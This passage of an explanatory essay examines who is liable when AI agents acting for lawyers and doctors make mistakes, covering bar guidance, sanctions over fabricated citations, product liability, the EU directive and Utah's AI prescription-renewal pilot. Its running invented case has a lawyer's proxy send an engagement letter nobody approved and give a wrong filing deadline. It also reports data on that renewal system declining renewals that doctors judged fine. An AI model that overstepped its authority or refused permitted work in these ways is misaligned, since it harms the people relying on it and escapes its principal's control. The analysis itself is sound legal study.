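California's limits allow an agent to prepare advice if a lawyer actually supervises and reviews it. Florida's draft would bar agents from some tasks even under supervision. This makes most sense for depositions, where review comes too late once the agent has asked the witness a question. It is harder to justify for negotiations by email, where a lawyer could approve each offer before the agent sends it.

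The draft also warns about routine work. A lawyer might ask an agent to manage her calendar, and the agent could then assign subagents to read her email, record her meetings and write to the people attending them. These tasks can disclose a client's secrets even though they don't sound like practising law, which is why the State Bar of California separately forbids agents to send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

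The timing of the review matters as much as whether it happens. Alabama's bar wants a human check before the agent acts, which would stop a proxy from answering anyone at night. Oregon's bar advises that the system alert a responsible lawyer to every exchange so that she can promptly read it and correct mistakes. Trained staff may do part of this for her. In the invented case, suppose the proxy replies late on Monday and the true deadline is Wednesday. A lawyer who reads the exchange on Tuesday morning can still save the claim. If the deadline was midnight on Monday, only Alabama's check would have helped. Some lawyers complain that full review is unworkable, but neither bar exempts busy practices.

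The Alabama State Bar also reprints ten "commandments" for legal AI agents, which Steven Cordero proposed in a 2025 article for the law firm Akerman. The first is that an agent should accept prompts only from the attorney, which a proxy that talks to the public can't follow. Another forbids agents to impersonate a human being, and a proxy tuned to sound like its owner comes close to doing that unless it identifies itself. The bar agrees with Cordero that such built-in principles can't replace a lawyer's oversight.

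A proxy can make its owner an accomplice to unauthorised practice of law, the offence of doing legal work without a licence. Alabama's example is a firm whose website chatbot answers specific legal questions without warning that it isn't an attorney and without a lawyer's review. The lawyer who deployed it may be responsible under Rule 5.3 and under the rules against unauthorised practice and misconduct. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the program is merely her assistant or her tool, since a tool can't practise law. The bar seems to mean that advice becomes unlicensed when no licensed person has exercised judgment over it, regardless of whose name is on it.

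### Clients the lawyer has never met

If the engagement letter makes the man a client, the lawyer owes him diligence and communication, and she can't provide either to someone she doesn't know about. A wrong answer alone might not create this problem.

The reasonable belief that Oregon law requires needs outward facts to support it, and a private hope is not enough. The state's Supreme Court looked for such facts in *In re Weidner*, the 1990 decision on which the Oregon State Bar relies. One is that the lawyer acted in a way that would lead a reasonable person to rely on her professional advice. An engagement letter from her own address would seem to qualify, and so might a confident, detailed answer in her usual style, even without a letter.

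Long before AI, courts held that lawyers could take on clients without meaning to. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman whose husband had been paralysed after medical treatment met a lawyer once and paid him nothing. He told her he didn't think she had a case, but didn't mention the two-year time limit for bringing one, which had passed by the time she consulted someone else. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that she had been his client and upheld a verdict of almost $650,000, although he hadn't agreed to represent her and probably thought he had turned her away. The proxy in the invented case went further, giving a date and sending a letter of engagement.

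A lawyer can owe duties even to a visitor who never becomes a client. Oregon lawyers must protect what a prospective client tells them, and sometimes must refuse to act against him. If the dismissed man describes his dispute to the proxy and his former employer calls the lawyer the next morning, she may already be unable to take the employer's case. She should promptly add his name to her conflict-checking system.

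A proxy also raises problems under the rules on advertising. More than one bar has said that a chatbot can mislead people, in breach of Rule 7.1, if it doesn't identify itself as a chatbot. The Oregon State Bar also points to its rules against soliciting anyone who the lawyer knows or should know is in no state to choose a lawyer sensibly. A chatbot might not notice, as a person on the telephone might, that a man who lost his job that afternoon is too distressed to sign anything.

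Clear disclaimers help the lawyer, but less so when the proxy's conduct contradicts them. A notice at the foot of a web page that "no attorney-client relationship is formed" offers little protection if the proxy then sends a letter that begins one.

### What courts have punished

Courts have ruled many times on who answers for AI errors, nearly always after a lawyer cited cases that don't exist. Their rulings have been consistent and have grown more severe.

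In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025, lawyers from Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of them added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions didn't check them either. The federal judge thought fines were no longer an effective deterrent. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and ordered them to show her decision to their clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases.

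England's Divisional Court dealt with two such matters together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five invented cases. She denied using AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The Divisional Court found that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to begin them. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited in two witness statements didn't exist. The client had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator too, so the client's use of the tool did not excuse him.

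California's Court of Appeal reached the same result in *Noland v. Land of the Free* in September 2025. The lawyer had written his own brief, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, and filed the new version without reading it closely. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000, although it accepted that he hadn't known the program could invent cases.

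Milder outcomes still occur. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Florida called a company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" but only warned its in-house lawyer. Licensing bodies have also acted. Colorado suspended a lawyer in 2023, in *People v. Crabill*, after he filed a motion citing fictitious cases and told the judge an intern was to blame. Mohebbi and Brewer mention three disciplinary matters over AI misuse that California's bar publicised in April 2026.

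These decisions support the professions' view, but they concern court filings, where it is easiest to apply. Each filing has a named person behind it who could have looked up the cited cases in a database. Florida has made the duty to check those cases explicit. Under a rule described in the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, a lawyer who signs a pleading states that she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced. The employment lawyer signed nothing, so a panel that treats her like the lawyer in *Noland* will have to say that letting a system speak in her name amounts to signing whatever it sends.

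### A law firm that is mostly software

England offers a different arrangement, in which AI does most of the legal work and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the hearing. The regulator's conditions resemble the American limits. The system takes a step only when the client approves it, and it can't suggest case law, because invented cases were the most likely error. One of the founders planned to check every document himself at first and only a sample later.

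Garfield weakens the idea that a licence can only cover advice a lawyer has personally thought through, even though it isn't a copy of anyone and its clients know they are using software. The regulator accepted that a solicitor can be accountable for a process, if the process is narrow and the solicitor can inspect it. A small debt claim fits those conditions better than an open-ended enquiry about a dismissal, where the proxy has to identify the problem before it can answer.

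A separate dispute concerned how much work an English solicitor may hand to other people. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the conduct of litigation to authorised persons. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, an employee without a practising certificate had run a claim for unpaid legal fees. The High Court held in September 2025 that such an employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but couldn't conduct it, even under supervision. This alarmed many firms that relied on unqualified staff to run cases. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in March 2026. It held that an unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised one, who must keep responsibility for them and properly direct and supervise the work. The supervision required depends on the task. Some steps need approval beforehand, while checking samples may be enough for routine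 work.

*Mazur* concerned human employees, and a court could decide that the same freedom doesn't extend to software. If the freedom does extend that far, an English lawyer can delegate more to a proxy than a lawyer in Alabama can. She could let it handle routine steps and read a sample of them, so long as she stays in control. The sample might well miss one wrong deadline among several hundred correct ones.

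### What medical boards expect

American doctors get their licences from state medical boards, which have said less about AI than the lawyers' bars but start from the same principle. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, adopted guidance in 2024 called *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the guidance, doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. They should be able to give their own reasons for following a recommendation, and should record their reasons for departing from one. Adopting a recommendation without any reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers.

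That last point is stricter than malpractice law, under which a patient who wasn't harmed has no claim. It is also a poor fit for an agent standing in for a doctor, because the federation has in mind a program that advises a doctor, who then decides. When the agent answers a patient directly, the doctor has no chance to accept or reject its recommendation before the patient reads it.

Since January 2025, a California statute known as AB 3030 has required clinics and doctors' offices to add a notice when generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical matters, and to explain how to reach a human. The state's medical boards can act against doctors who break the rule. The notice isn't needed if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The statute therefore permits unreviewed messages, as long as patients are told that AI wrote them. Lawyers' bars mostly don't accept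 such a notice as a substitute for a lawyer's review of legal advice.

Doctors may have less need of a complete ban because much of what patients ask is routine, such as when to stop eating before an operation. But lawyers get many routine questions too, and questions about filing deadlines seem to be among them. The market probably explains part of the difference, since patients often wait weeks to hear from a doctor and, without a labelled answer from a program, would have no answer in the meantime.

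### Reasonable steps and the lost claim

The rules on supervision require reasonable efforts, and a lawyer who makes them hasn't broken the rule even if her helper fails. Statements that a lawyer "remains fully responsible" therefore overstate her duty if they are read to mean that she must answer for every error. The Washington State Bar Association quotes an official comment that makes this explicit for confidentiality: if a client's information leaks although the lawyer made reasonable efforts to protect it, she has committed no violation. Whether her efforts were reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely the leak was, and how much additional safeguards would cost or interfere with the work.

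*Johnson v. Dunn* shows the same principle. The judge punished three lawyers but declined to punish their firm, Butler Snow. Firm policy required lawyers to get approval before using AI for legal research, and the judge found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent what happened.

Suppose the employment lawyer was similarly careful. She tested her proxy on questions about deadlines before it went live, told it not to give legal advice, posted a clear notice that it was a program and couldn't accept clients, and read its conversations every morning. Then the supplier released an overnight update that gave the proxy access to her outgoing mail, and the letter and the wrong date went out before she woke. A disciplinary panel in Oregon might well find that she had done what the rules require, but she would have more trouble in Alabama because nobody checked the proxy's messages before they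 reached the public.

If she had switched the proxy on and forgotten about it, a disciplinary panel would have an easy case. She could face discipline for leaving an unsupervised system to advise people in her name even if the man had lost nothing, for example because a friend had corrected the date and he had filed in time.

To be compensated, he has to sue for malpractice, and the bar rules help him only indirectly. The ABA's introduction to the Model Rules says that breaking a rule shouldn't by itself give anyone a right to sue, although a court may treat it as evidence that the lawyer fell short of the proper standard. The man would have to show that he was her client, or that she owed him care as a prospective one, and that her advice was negligent. He would also have to prove that the mistake caused him a loss, which usually means proving that he would have won against his employer.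 His claim was worth $200,000 only if it was good, so if the employer could prove it had dismissed him for stealing, he lost nothing by filing late.

In that lawsuit, a court could judge the reply as the careful lawyer's own advice, or judge only the care she took over the system. Agency law also leaves this choice open, and whether her testing and morning reviews would save her depends on it. The professions' principle favours judging the reply as her own advice, because a client who relies on a licensed professional's judgment gains little from learning that the professional chose her software sensibly.

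To guarantee that result, the law would have to make her duty non-delegable, like an English hospital trust's duty to its patients. The American bars haven't created such a duty for lawyers, and they couldn't, because they write disciplinary rules, while courts decide who pays damages. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that New York's bar wants to ensure that legal decisions are "in human hands". If the lawyer had made the decision herself, the man would probably have had the right date. Since she didn't, she may lose her licence if she is found to have committed misconduct, but he still has to persuade a different court that she owes him the money.

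## The view that the supplier should answer

The supplier, not the employment lawyer, built the proxy that lost the man his claim. The supplier decided how the proxy would work out a deadline, whether it could send a letter without asking the lawyer, and how much testing it needed before it went on sale. On this view, the supplier should pay for the proxy's mistakes, even though it never dealt with the man and has no licence to lose.

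### Why the supplier is well placed to pay

Suppose 4,000 lawyers subscribe to the same service, and the proxy confuses two filing deadlines about once in a thousand conversations. Any one lawyer may see this happen once in several years and put it down to bad luck. The supplier can see it dozens of times, trace it to its cause and correct it for every subscriber at once. If only the lawyers are liable, thousands of people must guard separately against a fault that none of them can repair. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a software fault, that is usually the company that maintains the software.

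The supplier can also spread the cost. A judgment for $200,000 could ruin a lawyer who practises alone, but divided among 4,000 subscribers it comes to $50 each. The supplier can add that to its price, and a supplier whose proxies make more mistakes will have to charge more.

Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made much the same argument in 1944, in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* A bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand, and she couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong. Traynor thought she shouldn't have to, because the company could anticipate such hazards and insure against them. His colleagues found for her on narrower grounds. In 1963 the court adopted his approach for defective products generally, and most other states followed.

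In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) adds that if companies could blame faulty AI for mistakes they would have to pay for had an employee made them, they would have a reason to replace lawyers and doctors with software, even if it was not as good. But Schneier would hold whoever deploys an AI agent responsible, and the lawyer deployed this one. His argument applies to the supplier only where the supplier itself deals with the public.

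Confidentiality weakens the claim that the supplier sees every failure. A careful lawyer will choose a service whose staff can't read her clients' conversations, so the supplier will learn of a wrong deadline only if somebody reports it. The supplier can still test the proxy on thousands of invented enquiries, which she can't do. A harder objection to answer is that the lawyer causes some faults herself. If the proxy took the deadline from a memo she wrote before the law changed, the supplier had no practical way to know the memo was out of date, and a rule that always made the supplier pay would give her less reason to remove old memos.

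### Is the proxy a product?

The law makes suppliers pay mainly through product liability, which in its strict form doesn't require proof that the maker was careless but applies only to products. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, along with other things that are sufficiently similar, and excludes services. A proxy that runs on the supplier's computers for a monthly fee looks much like a service.

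American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

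A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction for AI in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge let her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on a product liability theory, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

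The distinction creates a problem for the man who lost his claim. The proxy's ability to send engagement letters unasked is plainly part of its design, but he lost his claim because of the wrong deadline, which looks more like the content of a conversation.

### What counts as a defect, and who must prove it

Even if the proxy is a product, one wrong answer doesn't make it defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle. Claimants can rarely rely on this kind with software, because every copy is the same. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The third kind is a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions.

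The man's best argument would be that the supplier could have designed the proxy to check every deadline against a table of current time limits, or to hold back any reply containing a date until the lawyer had approved it. He would need an expert to explain this, and records that only the supplier has. The supplier would answer that its proxy gets fewer dates wrong than the average paralegal, and that a product needn't be perfect. It would also point out that it warned the lawyer to check the output. In American cases about prescription drugs and medical devices, a maker can usually satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to decide whether the treatment suits the patient. This reasoning, called the learned intermediary doctrine, is much less convincing when the professional was asleep and no one checked the proxy's reply before the man received it.

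England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability for defective products, but it is uncertain whether the act covers software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, took on a review of the act in 2025.

### The new European rules

The European Union settled the question about software in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or remotely. Member states must have the directive in national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A proxy already on sale stays under the 1985 directive, unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product in law.

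Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A maker can't escape liability by showing that the product was sound when it was sold if the defect came from an update under the maker's control. That would matter in the version of the invented case where an overnight update gave the proxy access to the lawyer's outgoing mail. The model developer can be liable along with the supplier if its model was a defective component, and none of these companies can exclude liability to the injured person by contract.

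The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely.

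Suppliers may still avoid liability when the harm comes from bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The recitals to the new directive, which explain its purpose, keep the rule that information isn't a product. A supplier could therefore argue that its software worked properly and merely produced bad information. Courts would probably reject this argument for a system whose whole function is to produce reliable answers, but they haven't yet had to decide.

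In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

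### Injured patients and clients who lose money

The American rules and the European directive mainly compensate for injury and property damage. Suppose a doctor's proxy tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner until the morning of an operation, and she bleeds badly. In Europe she could claim against the supplier under the new directive without proving carelessness. In the United States she might also have a product claim if the court agreed that the proxy was a product.

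The dismissed man has no such claim in either place. His $200,000 is pure economic loss, and the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The directive also wouldn't compensate the lawyer if the proxy wiped out nine years of her client files, because she used them for work.

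Courts apply this limit partly because financial losses spread easily from one person to another, and they fear exposing a company to claims with no foreseeable end. In 1986 the US Supreme Court also reasoned that when a product damages only itself, the buyer should rely on the contract, where the parties could have bargained over the risk. Neither reason fits the man's case well. Only people who wrote to the proxy might lose money, and he had no contract with the supplier in which to bargain over that risk. Still, a judge applying the present rules would very probably dismiss his product claim.

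The withdrawn directive might have helped him a little, depending on the country. It would have made it easier to prove claims for the kinds of loss that national law already compensates. French law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss for negligence, so a claimant there could have used the directive. German negligence law mostly bars such recovery, and the proposal wouldn't have changed that.

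In an American court, he could try suing the supplier for negligent misstatement. But that tort usually protects only a limited group of people whom the defendant meant to guide with its information. The supplier would argue that the lawyer offered the guidance, in her own name, and that it only provided the means. The lawyer has a more direct claim against the supplier under her contract, subject to any cap on damages.

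### Treating the supplier as an agent or a speaker

*Mobley v. Workday* offers another way to hold a supplier liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers that screened applicants with Workday's software rejected him. He sued Workday itself. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could plausibly be such an agent. Mobley alleges that the employers handed over one of their traditional functions, deciding whom to reject. He also alleges that Workday's software took part in those decisions and didn't just apply the employers' criteria mechanically.

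In May 2025 she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. In June 2026 PYMNTS still presented the case as a preview of how vendors might become directly liable.

The lawyer also handed over one of her own functions, answering people who want legal help. If the supplier is her agent, it is liable for its own torts even when she is liable too. But the man has no statute like the ones Mobley relies on, which place duties directly on the agent, so he must still show that the supplier owed him a duty to protect him from losing money.

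In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. According to Schneier, Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier compares such a summary to a newspaper article because it rewrites what other people wrote instead of pointing to it, as ordinary search results do.

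Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of search summaries, and calculates that this could mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That would require every search to produce a summary, so the figure is too high, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than users could be expected to catch.

The ruling helps the man because a supplier that tells people to check for themselves may not succeed with that defence in Germany. But Google publishes its summaries under its own name as part of its own business. The proxy wrote under the lawyer's name as part of her business, so the same reasoning would make the wrong deadline her statement, not the supplier's. The reasoning would better fit a company that offers advice to the public itself, as one has begun to do in Utah.

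### Prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people living in Utah. The system does work that a doctor would otherwise do, and the state has let the supplier take the doctor's place in several ways. The system isn't an AI proxy, though, because it isn't modelled on any particular doctor.

A 2024 Utah law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend some rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for one such test, of AI prescription renewals. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026),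 published in January, the Utah Department of Commerce described the programme as the first state programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks her about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

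Under the agreement, human review shrinks in stages. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, Nolan (2026) reports Doctronic's founders as saying that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and then a random 10%. That start would be much stricter, since 250 patients in total could include very few who take any one kind of drug.

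The agreement also changes who answers. Utah's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if he relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. So in the later stages, a doctor can be named on a prescription he never looked at without risking his licence. Lawyers' bars have refused to allow anything like this. In exchange, Doctronic accepts full responsibility for monitoring and operating the service, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time. Injured patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have.

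### The doctors' objections and the first results

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had begun. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, described how the state had treated the board: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have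 a say in it."

National groups objected too. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement between the system and its reviewers doesn't prove the system is safe to use alone. The college also wants developers to be accountable for how their systems perform, and considers it unresolved who is liable when a patient is injured.

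The first five months of data give some support to both sides. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. If that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 720 recommended renewals, of which about 20 would be accepted by neither doctor on the information available. Doctors thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

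The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Seven months in, the programme was still in its first stage, and the state had formed a working group with the board.

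### Who would pay an injured patient

Doctronic told Nolan that it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI, and that this ensures the law holds the system to the same standards as a doctor. A policy can't ensure that, because it pays only if the company is liable. The agreement with the state also doesn't require Doctronic to carry one.

Doctronic's terms of service denied that it could be liable for malpractice at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6, reasoning that the company was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the denial and, for renewals, stop disclaiming a doctor-patient relationship and lift its cap on damages. It also proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and adding screening questions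 before every renewal of certain blood thinners.

Suppose a patient on one of those blood thinners has recently started taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding, and she has a serious bleed after the system renews her prescription. During the first stage, she can sue the doctor who approved the renewal. Doctronic, whose *Terms of Service* describe the Utah service as "physician-authorized", may blame him too. In the last stage, there may be no such doctor. Her original doctor may not even know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves patients to tell him, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). She would then be left with a claim against the company, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company would have a prescribing doctor's responsibility.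 She said courts haven't settled this, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Part of the uncertainty is whether Doctronic's system is a medical device or something more like a practitioner. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that it meets the federal Food and Drug Administration's definition of a medical device, while Utah and the company treat prescribing as medical practice, which states regulate. If the system is a device, the patient would naturally claim that the product was defective. If it is more like a practitioner, she would claim malpractice. Bressman would prefer to license such systems, with national standards for testing them before they treat anyone. That might make them safer, but it wouldn't by itself determine who pays.

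She is still better off than the man with the lost claim, because she has a physical injury and the company that made the system dealt with her under its own name.

### Two opposing bills in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming wants the professional to bear the risk. In June 2025 she introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors that occur when a professional uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of how its model was tested and where it fails, along with the main instructions that govern its behaviour, and keep both up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud or deliberate misconduct.

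The case for the bill resembles the learned intermediary doctrine. A doctor or lawyer can read the documentation, decide when to rely on the product and insure against mistakes. In return for immunity, developers would have to disclose weaknesses they might otherwise withhold. This arrangement works best for a tool that helps a lawyer write a memo. She might learn from the documentation that a model gets one date in a thousand wrong, but not which one, and with a proxy she doesn't see the date before the client does. The bill also assumes that the professional exercises her own judgment, so it probably wouldn't protect the supplier when the proxy answered the man while she slept.

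Senators Dick Durbin of Illinois and Josh Hawley of Missouri take the opposite approach in the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about performance. Developers couldn't use contract terms to waive that liability. A business that deploys a system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it.

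The part of the bill that would matter most to the man is its definition of harm, which includes financial injury. It would let him sue the supplier for his $200,000, which neither ordinary American product liability law nor the new European directive allows. He would still have to prove that his claim against his employer was a good one and that the proxy was defective, probably by showing that a safer design was reasonably available.

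Both bills went to Senate committees in 2025. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, when Lummis and Durbin are due to leave the Senate.

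## The view that responsibility should follow control

Of the two bills before Congress, Lummis's would put most of the risk on the professional, and Durbin and Hawley's would put most of it on the developer. Some lawyers, economists and doctors doubt that either choice is right for every mistake. They would divide responsibility among the professional, her firm, the supplier and the model developer according to what each could have known and changed.

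Several of these parties had some control over the proxy that lost the man his claim. The lawyer could have deleted her outdated memos and blocked the proxy's access to her outgoing mail. The supplier could have checked every date against current law and held letters for approval. The model developer could have trained its model to flag uncertain dates, although it couldn't know that this lawyer's proxy would use the model for filing deadlines. She practises alone, but if she had been an associate, her firm might have chosen the product, ordered her to use it and left her no time to read its replies.

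### The cheapest precaution

The economic case for this view builds on Calabresi's idea that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. Suppose wrong deadlines cost the clients of the supplier's 4,000 subscribers $2 million a year. The supplier could prevent nearly all of these mistakes for $200,000 a year by checking dates against an up-to-date table. The lawyers could also prevent them by reading every reply before it goes out, but if that took each lawyer two hours a week, at $100 an hour, it would cost about $40 million a year. The supplier would therefore build the table if it had to pay for the mistakes, whereas if only the lawyers had to pay, they still wouldn't read every reply, because paying would be cheaper.

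The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, people would find the cheap solution no matter who was liable. The lawyers would pay the supplier to build the table. But a lawyer who subscribes online can rarely negotiate, and the man had no chance to bargain with anyone before he wrote in. Who the law holds liable therefore affects how many mistakes happen.

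This view would put responsibility on the lawyer if the proxy took the wrong date from one of her old memos, because she could find and remove the memo much more cheaply than the supplier could. Some precautions depend on both parties. An approval step is useless unless the supplier builds it and the lawyer reads what it holds back. If the supplier paid for every loss, she would have less reason to read letters before approving them. The argument therefore supports dividing responsibility mistake by mistake rather than making one party pay for everything.

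A judge would have to estimate these costs after the event, often from evidence that the parties supply, and a cruder rule might do nearly as well. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) models a doctor who can give the standard treatment, use her own judgment or follow an AI recommendation that may be wrong. A regulator sets her liability without knowing how skilled she is. In many conditions, one level of liability for every doctor who departs from standard care works as well as liability set with knowledge of each doctor's skill. In some conditions, the best level of liability rises before it falls as AI improves, contrary to the common assumption that better AI should mean lighter liability for doctors. The model covers only the doctor, so it can't settle how much a supplier should pay, but it is a reason to be wary of very finely adjusted rules.

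### How large a part the AI played

One way to avoid estimating costs is to look at how much of the work the AI did. *When physicians and AI work together, who is accountable?* (*Nature*, July 28, 2026) proposes a staging system in which the size of the AI's role in a patient's care helps identify who is responsible when that care fails.

On this approach, a doctor would answer for most of what she sends if her proxy only drafts replies for her to edit. If it answers patients overnight without her, more of the responsibility would move to the companies behind it. A hospital could work out which stage the proxy is at before anything goes wrong, so that the doctor and her insurer know how much she would answer for. But the size of the AI's role is an imperfect guide to control. A doctor who stops reading the drafts has chosen to enlarge the AI's role, and it would be odd if this reduced her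 responsibility. A large role also doesn't show whether the supplier, the hospital or the model developer should answer for it.

The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay treat the AI agent as a "non-personal" agent in law and attribute its conduct to identifiable people. The man could then turn to the lawyer who deployed the proxy and to whoever at the supplier let it send letters. This eases the worry that there is nobody to sue. It still requires some test of control, because a proxy made from one person's files and run on a company's model has more than one identifiable person behind it.

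### Where the task went off course

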